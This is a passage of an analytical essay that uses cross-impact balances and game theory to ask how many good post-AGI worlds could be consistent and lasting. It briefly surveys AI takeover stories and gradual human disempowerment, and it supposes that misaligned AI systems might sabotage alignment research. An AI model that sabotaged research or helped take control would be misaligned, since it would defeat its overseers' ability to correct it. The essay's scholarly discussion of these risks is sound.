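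A cross-impact matrix defines such a game if each variable is a player and its states are the player's strategies. When variable *i* is in state *z*ᵢ and variable *j* in state *z*ⱼ, player *j* receives *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ). Its whole payoff is

*u*ⱼ(*z*) = Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ),

which is the impact score of its present state. If *j* switches to state *l* while the others stay put, it receives Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*) instead. In a *pure Nash equilibrium*, no such switch raises any player's payoff, which is exactly what the consistency inequality requires.

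In a pure equilibrium, no player randomises. Every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but some games have no pure equilibrium. A matrix may therefore lack a consistent scenario, as with the cycle of accidents and rules.

*Social Network Games* also proves that deciding whether a polymatrix game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. A computer can check four million scenarios one by one, but not the 3⁵⁰ scenarios of a field with fifty three-state variables. Ross and Ross consider full enumeration feasible only for small fields. In a very large field, a good world may be missing from the results because the search never reached it.

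The players' preferences come from the panel. Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026), in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, stress that consistent scenarios are equilibria of one panel's judgement and that nobody has estimated them from data. The scores only rank influences, yet CIB adds them as if the steps between them were equal. Two influences of +2 outweigh one of +3, but the single influence would outweigh them if the panel had labelled its strongest influence +5 instead of +3.

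### One consistent scenario on average

Suppose a panel knows nothing and fills in every cell at random, with numbers fine enough that ties never occur. Pick any scenario. A variable with *s* states has *s* impact scores, and because the panel treats the states alike, each is equally likely to be the highest. The variable is therefore in its best-supported state with probability 1/*s*. Different scores bear on different variables, so the probabilities multiply:

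*P*(consistent) = 1/*n*₁ × 1/*n*₂ × … × 1/*n*ₖ = 1/*N*,

where *N* is the number of scenarios. Since there are *N* scenarios, the expected number of consistent ones is *N* × 1/*N* = 1.

Chance alone would produce exactly 1 consistent future on average, whether the field has eight scenarios or 4.05 million. *Random Boolean Networks* (Drossel, 2007) gives a similar proof that networks of on-off switches have an average of one *fixed point*, a state that the network never leaves. Biologists use these networks as simple models of gene regulation.

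The share of scenarios that are consistent depends heavily on the size of the field. Suppose an analyst adds a two-state variable that the others influence but that influences nothing itself, such as whether historians will approve of the decade. Barring ties, each consistent scenario determines the new variable's state, so the number of consistent scenarios stays the same while the field doubles, and the share halves. Adding ten such variables would divide the share by 1,024 while leaving the number of consistent scenarios unchanged.

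Random matrices can average one consistent future even if most have none or several. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) reports that when every payoff in a game is drawn independently, the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the game grows. About 37 per cent of large games of this kind have no pure equilibrium, 37 per cent have one, and 26 per cent have more.

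Matrices may vary more than this, because scenarios that share most of their states also share most of their scores and tend to pass or fail together. Drossel warns that a few Boolean networks may have many fixed points while most have none. *Fixed-points in Random Boolean Networks* (2012) searched 50 networks of each of two types and found no fixed point in 15 of one type and 23 of the other, although the averages were 1.08 and 0.88 fixed points per network. A matrix with no consistent scenario is therefore not unusual.

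### What ties add

Panels score in whole numbers, so ties are common, and CIB accepts them. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019), in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, work out the effect when every player has two strategies. Let *a* be the probability that a variable's two states tie. The alternative then outscores the present state with probability (1 − *a*)/2, so the present state passes with probability (1 + *a*)/2. With *k* variables there are 2ᵏ scenarios, and the expected number of consistent ones is

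2ᵏ × ((1 + *a*)/2)ᵏ = (1 + *a*)ᵏ.

If each state must score strictly higher than its alternative, the expected number is (1 − *a*)ᵏ. For 11 variables, small changes in *a* matter a great deal:

| Probability of a tie | Expected consistent scenarios | Expected strictly consistent scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 17.9 | 0.02 |

The Polycrisis Core Model also has 11 variables, and nine of the 11 consistent scenarios that Homer-Dixon and colleagues found depend on ties. The formula is only a rough guide for this model because its variables have three to five states, so it can't establish that the model behaves like a random matrix with *a* slightly above 0.2.

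With more than two states, 1 + *a* becomes the average number of states that share the top score. Suppose 40 per cent of the model's scores were 0, 40 per cent ±1, 15 per cent ±2 and 5 per cent ±3, all placed at random. A rough calculation then gives an average of three or four consistent scenarios, of which about 0.2 would be strictly consistent. The real matrix has 11 consistent scenarios, two of them strictly consistent, which is more than chance would produce under these assumptions. A larger share of zeros, however, would create more ties and raise the number expected by chance.

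### Influences that return or oppose one another

In a random matrix, one variable's influence on another is unrelated to the influence in the opposite direction. In real systems the two are often related, and Weimer-Jehle proves what this implies in two extreme cases.

In a *symmetric* matrix, any two states influence each other equally. For example, a treaty might promote trust between rivals as strongly as trust promotes the treaty. If one variable moves to a state whose impact score is higher by *Ω*, it receives *Ω* more from the others and, by symmetry, gives them *Ω* more, so the total impact score rises by 2*Ω*. The total cannot rise forever because the number of scenarios is finite. Repeatedly moving one variable at a time to a higher-scoring state must therefore end in a consistent scenario, and the scenario with the highest total is always consistent.

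A symmetric matrix thus always has at least one lasting world, though it may be a terrible one. Chance also produces more lasting worlds when the matrix is symmetric. In *On the number of limit cycles in asymmetric neural networks*, Hwang, Folli and colleagues (2018) study networks of two-state neurons that change by the same rule as global succession does when the scores are mirror images. In large symmetric networks, the average number of fixed points grows in proportion to e^(0.199*k*). Adding ten variables therefore multiplies that average by about seven, but it multiplies the number of scenarios by 1,024, so the share of scenarios that last falls by a factor of about 140.

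Random games show a similar pattern. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (2022) notes that the number of pure equilibria grows without limit when the players' payoffs are positively correlated. According to Amiet and colleagues, this number tends towards zero when the correlation is negative.

The proof for symmetric matrices also shows when the total impact score can serve as the depth of a basin, as Homer-Dixon uses it. If the matrix is symmetric, any single change that improves one variable's score also raises the total, so consistent scenarios are local peaks. Without symmetry, a change that improves one variable's score may lower the others' scores by more. Among the five acquaintances, the total fell from 12 to 10 on the way to their consistent scenario. Ross and colleagues point out that experts judge the two directions of influence separately,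 so the scores need not match, and when they don't, the total is an unreliable guide to stability.

In an *antisymmetric* matrix, the score for one factor's effect on another has the opposite sign to the score for the reverse effect. For example, accidents encourage strict rules, while strict rules make accidents less likely. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (2024) calls the corresponding games zero-sum. Weimer-Jehle proves that such a matrix has at most one strictly consistent scenario.

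An antisymmetric matrix allows at most one strictly consistent world. The states of a strictly consistent world must support one another more in total than they support the states of any other world. In an antisymmetric matrix, the support among a world's own states adds up to zero, because the scores for any two states' effects on each other cancel. A strictly consistent world's total support for any other world must therefore be negative. If two worlds were strictly consistent, the totals in both directions between them would be negative, but antisymmetry requires these totals to have opposite signs.

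If a bad world is strictly consistent in such a matrix, no good world can be. More often, no world of either kind is strictly consistent. Hwang and colleagues note that antisymmetric networks have only cycles of length four, like the one between accidents and rules.

Cycles are common even when the two directions are unrelated. In simulations by Hwang and colleagues, fixed points and cycles together averaged about 0.35*k* + 1.2 for *k* variables, or about five for 11 variables. On average, only about one of those five would be a consistent scenario.

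If scores are mirror images, all variables have two states and ties never occur, consistent scenarios come in pairs, as the good and bad worlds did in the three-variable example. The average number of consistent scenarios is still one, but a matrix that has any must have at least two, so at least half of such random matrices have none.

None of these theorems implies that good worlds are rare or common in general. Because CIB can represent any finite system, a panel's scores could make every lasting world good or every one bad, so evidence for either has to come from the reasons for the scores.

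### Excluding pairs at random

Chance is harsher in morphological analysis. A scenario with *k* variables contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of states and survives only if the panel excludes none of them. If the panel excluded each possible pair with probability *p*, the expected number of survivors would be

*N* × (1 − *p*)^(*k*(*k* − 1)/2).

Kilian and colleagues' field has 14 variables, so each of its 15,116,544 scenarios contains 91 pairs. The next table compares it with the earlier field of six four-state variables, whose scenarios contain 15 pairs each.

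| Share of state pairs excluded | Survivors of 4,096 (6 variables) | Survivors of 15,116,544 (14 variables) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2,802 | about 1.5 million |
| 5% | 1,898 | about 142,000 |
| 10% | 843 | about 1,000 |
| 20% | 144 | 0.02 |

If the expected number of surviving worlds is 0.02, the chance that any survive is at most 2 per cent. The larger field has about 980 pairs of states. If a panel excluded 98 of them at random, a thousand worlds would survive on average, but excluding twice as many pairs would almost certainly leave none. The expected number falls to 1 when the panel excludes 16.6 per cent of the pairs.

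Xu and Li, in *Exact Phase Transitions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, study a family of random problems where the number of states per variable grows with the number of variables. They prove that the change from solvable to unsolvable becomes abrupt as these problems get larger. Almost all very large problems have solutions when the expected number of solutions is above one, and almost none do when it is below one. In a post-AGI field with many variables, a slightly stricter panel could therefore change the result from many possible worlds to none, even if the panel had learned nothing new about AI.

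The same arithmetic applies to Ritchey's observation that between 1 and 10 per cent of scenarios usually survive. If a panel excluded pairs at random, it would reach that range by excluding only 2.5 to 5 per cent of them in the larger field, but 14 to 26 per cent in the smaller one. A survival rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how many pairs the panel excluded.

Real exclusions are not random, and comparing them with chance can show whether they overlap more than random ones would. In their study of Earth's technosphere, Haqq-Misra and colleagues excluded 8 of 20 pairs in their political field. Random exclusions would leave about three of its 16 combinations, and theirs left exactly three. In the technology field they excluded 50 of 113 pairs, which at random would leave about one of 360 combinations, but theirs left 11. Many of those exclusions must have ruled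 out the same combinations, as would happen if certain kinds of technology clashed with many others. Few combinations survived in either field mainly because the study excluded more than a third of the pairs.

### Good worlds that are rare by definition

The definition of catastrophe can also make good worlds look rare before anyone tests consistency. Suppose five variables have three states each and one state of each variable is catastrophic, such as permanent loss of control or a nuclear war. A world avoids catastrophe only if all five variables avoid their worst state, which leaves

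(2/3)⁵ = 32/243 ≈ 13 per cent

of the scenarios. With ten such variables, the share is less than 2 per cent. If a catastrophe instead required all five worst states together, 242 of the 243 scenarios would avoid it.

In a random matrix, every scenario has the same chance of being consistent. If the expected number of consistent scenarios is 1 and 13 per cent of all scenarios are non-catastrophic, the expected number of consistent non-catastrophic scenarios is 0.13. At least 87 per cent of such matrices would therefore contain none, even though the scores are not biased against non-catastrophic scenarios.

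A fairer test compares two shares. One is *G*/*C*, the non-catastrophic share of the consistent scenarios. The other is *G*₀/*N*, the non-catastrophic share of the whole field. The ratio

(*G*/*C*) ÷ (*G*₀/*N*)

is about 1 if consistency has nothing to do with catastrophe. A ratio well below 1 would be evidence that good worlds tend to undermine themselves, and one well above 1 that they tend to hold together. In Kilian and colleagues' field, no scenario has working alignment, so the ratio for aligned worlds is undefined and the study cannot count for or against them.

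Small samples make the ratio unreliable. If 11 of the 243 scenarios survived a test unrelated to catastrophe, there would be about a 20 per cent chance that all 11 were catastrophic. If those 11 formed six groups of near-duplicates, as in the Polycrisis Core Model, the chance would be over 40 per cent.

In that model, the "Hope" scenario has the best possible state in nine of the 11 variables. If each variable has a single best state, only 556 of the 4.05 million scenarios do at least as well, or about one in 7,300. Among the consistent scenarios, the share is one in 11, so scenarios this good are over 600 times more common there than among all scenarios.

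However, very bad worlds are over-represented too, as one would expect if states promote others of their own kind. "Mad Max", one of the 11, has the worst state in eight variables, which is true of about one scenario in 760. Both ratios are inflated because the cut-offs of nine and eight come from the scenarios themselves. An analyst of post-AGI worlds could avoid this by defining a good world, and computing the share of the field that fits the definition, before solving the matrix.

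## Which good post-AGI worlds could last

An analyst who defines a good world in advance must also define what it means for that world to last. Cross-impact balances tests for only one of the four things people mean by a "stable" future.

### Four meanings of "stable"

A world might be:

- *free of contradiction*, if all its parts can exist together;
- *self-reinforcing*, if the rest of the world supports each part at least as much as any alternative to it;
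- *resistant to shocks*, if it recovers after a war, an epidemic or a disruptive invention;
- *lasting*, if it actually continues for centuries.

Suppose ten countries have AGI, and inspectors enforce a limit on anything more powerful. These conditions don't contradict each other. They also reinforce each other if inspections deter cheating and governments keep admitting inspectors because no one cheats. A war could still end the arrangement by driving the inspectors out. Even if it survived every war, it might fail after sixty years because better algorithms let someone break the limit with a roomful of computers that inspectors can't find.

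A world can also last without reinforcing itself. For example, a treaty might survive for two centuries even though most governments want to leave it, because the vote to leave always narrowly fails.

Advanced AI could make many kinds of world last longer, both good and bad. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares history to a ball that rolls over hills and eventually settles in a valley. Until now, death, rebellion, foreign rivals and new inventions have kept the ball moving. AI systems do not age, and copies of them could pursue the same goals for millions of years. They could also help a government prevent rebellions, and disruptive inventions would become rarer once researchers had made most of the possible discoveries.

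### Extinction needs no upkeep

Human extinction would be permanent, but a good world lasts only as long as it avoids catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, a good world has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
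|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

No world can last forever under a constant risk of catastrophe, however small. The yearly risk has to fall fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every century, the sum is 0.2, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 82 per cent.

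Rulers might reduce the risk of losing power in a similar way, which MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*. A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for another forty. If each stage has a 10 per cent chance of failure, the government has a 48 per cent chance of getting through seven stages, which cover 1,270 years. If it had to secure itself afresh every ten years at the same risk, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 0.003 per cent. A treaty organisation could improve its chances of lasting in the same way if it used each quiet decade to improve its inspections.

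Other catastrophes are less clearly permanent than extinction. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. If they lost control for fifty years and then regained it, that would not count as a catastrophe in this sense. Some bad worlds are therefore catastrophic only if they last, and, like good worlds, they may not.

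A good future can last without keeping any particular arrangement, as long as it avoids catastrophe. Suppose a treaty has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, but nine in ten failures lead to another tolerable arrangement that is no riskier. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then 0.1 per cent.

### Good worlds that keep changing

Consistent scenarios are the fixed points of succession, so a good future that keeps moving from one arrangement to another may contain no consistent scenarios. In a healthy democracy, for example, each government may cause the discontent that brings the opposition to power. If government and public mood are variables in a matrix, the consistency test will reject every stage of this cycle, even though the cycle may be what keeps the country free.

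Some proposals build in change through expiry dates, which would count as defects in a search for fixed points. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after 19 years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed. Its example is Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and negotiations for a definitive agreement started five years later.

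*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes *destination* visions, which specify an end state, from *generator* visions, which specify a process and leave its results open. The consistency test suits destinations. For generators, an analyst could mark every catastrophic scenario in the field and count the starting points from which succession never reaches one. The count would include starting points that lead to harmless cycles, such as the earlier one of small accidents and changing rules. Because the count assumes fixed scores and no shocks, it wouldn't show that any of these futures lasts for centuries.

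### Four reasons to expect few lasting worlds

The argument that few good post-AGI worlds could last rests on the risks of both shared and concentrated power. If many actors are powerful, competition and dangerous technology threaten them. If only one is powerful, it may abuse its position. In either case, ordinary people may lose their influence once nobody needs their work.

*Competition weakens safeguards.* Firms that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to firms that hand those decisions to AI, and countries face the same pressure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which world leaders sign several agreements to limit automation. The agreements fail because a country that cheats captures the world market while its rivals' companies struggle.

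The usual reply is that governments deal with each other repeatedly. Forethought argues that spies would soon notice if either the United States or China sped up, so each could respond to the other's cheating. In Gan's model, a government gets 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating on a partner and 1 for a race. If these payoffs recur every round and one act of cheating starts a permanent race, a government gains nothing overall by cheating as long as it values each round at least 32 per cent as much as the one before.

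This reply fails if a single act of cheating can win everything. Suppose each round matters 90 per cent as much as the one before, and a successful cheat receives 3.2 in every round from then on. Restraint is then worth 25 in total, and cheating is worth 12.2 plus 19.8 times its chance of success. Cheating is therefore the better choice if that chance exceeds about 65 per cent. One successful cheat is more likely to be decisive in a fast takeoff, which is also where the premise is most convincing.

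*Human influence fades.* *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. About 60 per cent of US national output goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output, so most businesses depend on people as workers or customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers might refuse an order.

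If AI does the work, these needs disappear. Governments that live on oil revenue can already become less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy, the state and culture would not necessarily correct one another. Companies could use their profits from AI to influence laws and public opinion, which would bring them more profits. A government could share the profits out, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. People might lose their say in what happens even if no AI system seizes power, and they might stay rich for a long time while losing it.

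*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, points out that people who lose their wages can still own capital. Governments could also levy a tax of more than 50 per cent on any income that AI systems earn. If alignment works, leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and only a few dozen people in the leading governments and companies would have to coordinate. The notes estimate that a future in which alignment works but *everyone* is disempowered is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

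They also question whether AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Systems aligned enough to help with alignment research would improve their successors, while worse ones might sabotage the research or fail to help. Successive systems would therefore tend to become either well aligned or badly misaligned.

In the short run the reply is persuasive for the people at the top, but less so for everyone else, because the ownership of capital is very unequal and the state has to enforce it. Small yearly shifts in wealth also add up over centuries. Suppose people hold 99 per cent of all wealth, and the ratio of AI-held to human-held wealth grows by 1 per cent a year. People's share falls below half after about 460 years, or after about 94 years if the ratio grows by 5 per cent a year. According to the notes, the assumption behind this calculation is doubtful because there is no competitive pressure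 for AI systems to own wealth at all.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that reinforces the danger but leave out feedback that would resist it, such as political movements, conflict, and people's tendency to push back when they feel they are losing their freedom. In a cross-impact matrix, this would mean omitting many of the negative scores. The criticism is fair, though resistance does not always succeed. Strikes are also more effective before AI replaces the strikers, so the timing of a reaction may matter as much as its strength.

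*Dangerous technology spreads.* If 1,000 groups could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the total risk is about 0.1 per cent a year. With a million such groups, it is about 63 per cent. Worlds that share power widely seem to need wide access to powerful AI, which also makes misuse easier.

Defence might, however, improve faster than attack. MacAskill thinks defence could one day have a permanent advantage, perhaps because distance would protect settlements around other stars. But past advantages, such as those of castles and trenches, were temporary. A planet-wide defence would also have to work against every dangerous technology, including some that nobody has invented yet.

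*Concentrated power corrupts.* Forethought warns that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A world dictator would never have to listen to an opposing argument, might not die, and could have a population designed to approve of the regime. But a dictator could choose to give up power, and a single authority could be a coalition with internal checks. Even a lasting human tyranny would not count as a catastrophe under the definition used here, because humans would still control the future. This premise is therefore a reason to expect few good worlds, but not to expect few non-catastrophic ones.

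### An enforced international limit

Under this proposal, countries that have AGI agree either not to build anything much more powerful or to approach it slowly. Forethought suggests limiting how many chips or power stations each country may build in a year. Countries can see each other's power stations, and neither the American nor the Chinese leadership would want to risk its position in an economy that doubles every six months. Later, the two countries could design all their military and police AI to obey the treaty, if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

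Limits on AI are most vulnerable to progress in software, because better algorithms can produce more capable AI from the same chips. MacAskill concedes that laws against such progress would be hard to enforce. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller projects. A limit that worked at first would therefore become weaker each year unless governments tightened it or verification improved as quickly as the algorithms.

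### A balance among many aligned systems

Power could instead stay divided among many people, companies and countries, each with AI that serves them faithfully. *Mapping Positive Visions* describes three conditions that would support one another. Abundance gives everyone less reason to fight, AI negotiators make agreements easy to reach and enforce, and strong defences make attacks unprofitable.

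Abundance makes actors more willing to share only if extra wealth matters less to them as they get richer. MacAskill argues that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. The two are equally good for an actor that values wealth in proportion to its amount, but if the value of a share is its square root, the certain share is worth 0.89 and the gamble 0.80. An actor that wants as much as possible therefore has less reason to accept the certain share. Abundance also can't satisfy everyone who wants the highest status, because no amount of production can give it to all of them.

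Defence is probably the condition most likely to fail. Abundance and easy negotiation do not protect anyone from a neighbour who can win a war within hours. The danger may be greatest before abundance arrives, when everyone expects the early winners to keep what they take.

### A single trusted authority

One government or coalition could write a constitution and have AGI enforce it. In Forethought's account, the founders align an AGI with the constitution and give it enough power to prevent violations. They store copies of the AGI in several places, in case someone destroys one, and occasionally reload the original to check that later systems interpret the constitution the same way. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant.

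Once running, this proposal has the strongest links of the four. It is most likely to fail at the start, because the founders may be untrustworthy or choose the wrong goals, and the system would preserve either mistake as reliably as a good constitution. A small group might also secretly make the AI loyal to them. Forethought recommends thorough testing, several suppliers of military AI, and oversight by more than one branch of government. These precautions help only if the founders take them before the AGI has power.

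Supporters of pluralism cannot avoid the problem entirely. Some propose that everyone should have the right to leave any community, so that nobody is trapped in someone else's utopia. But an authority has to enforce that right, even against the strongest community, and nobody can have the right to leave that authority's reach.

### A long period of keeping options open

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that we know too little to choose a final destination. It proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Viatopia would plausibly have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, and careful procedures for major decisions. People there could disagree about the ideal future but agree not to settle the question yet. Laws that expire and a delay in claiming resources in space would help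 them keep their options open.

A waiting period is most likely to fail at providing the security that makes it safe to wait. *Mapping Positive Visions* points out that removing almost all existential risk probably requires large and irreversible decisions about global government and AI, which are the decisions that people wanted to postpone. Anyone who could gain by moving first also has a reason not to wait. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a company or country that captured much of it could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. A waiting period would probably depend on a treaty, a balance of power or a single authority to prevent this, and would be likely to fail in the same way as the arrangement it depended on.

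### A narrow target of a different kind

MacAskill also argues that great futures are a narrow target, but this differs from the case for rarity because his standard is much higher than avoiding catastrophe. His *near-best* futures have at least 90 per cent of the value of the best future humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well. A world without war or poverty could fall far short of that.

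He thinks humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, but that the future it then gets will probably be less than 10 per cent as good as it could be. If the figures are exactly 80 and 10 per cent, eliminating the risk of catastrophe adds

0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent

of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. He admits that nobody knows how feasible such improvements are. His figure for survival is a probability for one century, so it says little about how many kinds of world could last for ten.

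### How many good worlds have people described?

Writers have worked out the bad worlds in more detail than the good ones. A typology of seven prominent takeover stories sorts them by whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and whether the systems' bad goals arise because developers trained for the wrong objective or because the systems learned a different one. Two answers to each question give eight combinations. Adding "aligned" as a third answer to the last question would give 12, but the typology has no stories for the four new combinations. The omission was deliberate, since the typology is about takeovers, but it means nobody can use it to estimate how often the same variables produce a good world.

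*60+ Possible Futures*, an online brainstorm, is much broader, with 73 entries. Of these, 22 have no AGI and eight have an AGI that leads to human extinction. People survive alongside AGI in the other 43, but in about a dozen of those they have clearly lost control of the future, for instance because an AI keeps them in a zoo or in permanent passive bliss. That leaves about 30. *Mapping Positive Visions* adds five broad groups of visions and five shorter ones, though a few of these, such as a bargain that leaves most of the universe to AI, may not be free of catastrophe.

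Before a consistency test, a description of a world should give a state for takeoff speed, alignment and competition, and explain what keeps that world as it is. The next table applies this standard. Its counts depend on judgement, and another reader might move a few entries.

| Collection | Descriptions | AGI without catastrophe | Also explain what keeps the world going | Also give all three variables |
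|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover stories | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Mapping Positive Visions* | 10 | up to 10 | 2 | 0 |
| *60+ Possible Futures* | 73 | about 30 | 5 | 0 |

The two in *Mapping Positive Visions* are the balance supported by abundance and a "stratified utopia". In the stratified utopia, people with ordinary tastes keep the Earth and those with cosmic ambitions get distant galaxies, so neither group wants what the other has. The five entries in *60+ Possible Futures* are very short. In one, personal AI assistants "keep each other in check". In another, no agent is stronger than all the others combined. The other three have an AI that steps in only to prevent a rival AI or a disaster. Two of those three are the only entries in the list set "centuries later".

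Descriptions of good post-AGI worlds rarely explain what would make the good outcome hard to reverse, whereas takeover stories usually explain when the takeover becomes irreversible. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies ways in which humanity might survive. In its alignment story, as Cappelen and colleagues explain in a reply to critics, AI becomes extremely powerful, but humanity survives because people have aligned it. The story does not explain how people then govern themselves. MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that, although he is a moral philosopher, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

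One explanation for the gap is that few such worlds are possible, so anyone who tries to describe one in detail gets stuck. *Mapping Positive Visions* suggests another, which is that describing a good future requires choices about values on which people differ, whereas nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad. The survey also finds that most visions skip the dangerous period in which people would have to build the world described. That omission fits both explanations, since there may be no path through that period, or nobody may have looked for one.

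Part of the gap is also deliberate. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, left out worlds it considered less relevant to policy. Its "Licensed utopia" comes closest to a testable description of a good world, but it covers only about a year of inspections and shared tax revenue. To extend it, a panel would have to decide how the inspectors keep up with better algorithms, what happens when one signatory gets far ahead, and why governments would keep sharing the money once they no longer needed their citizens' work.
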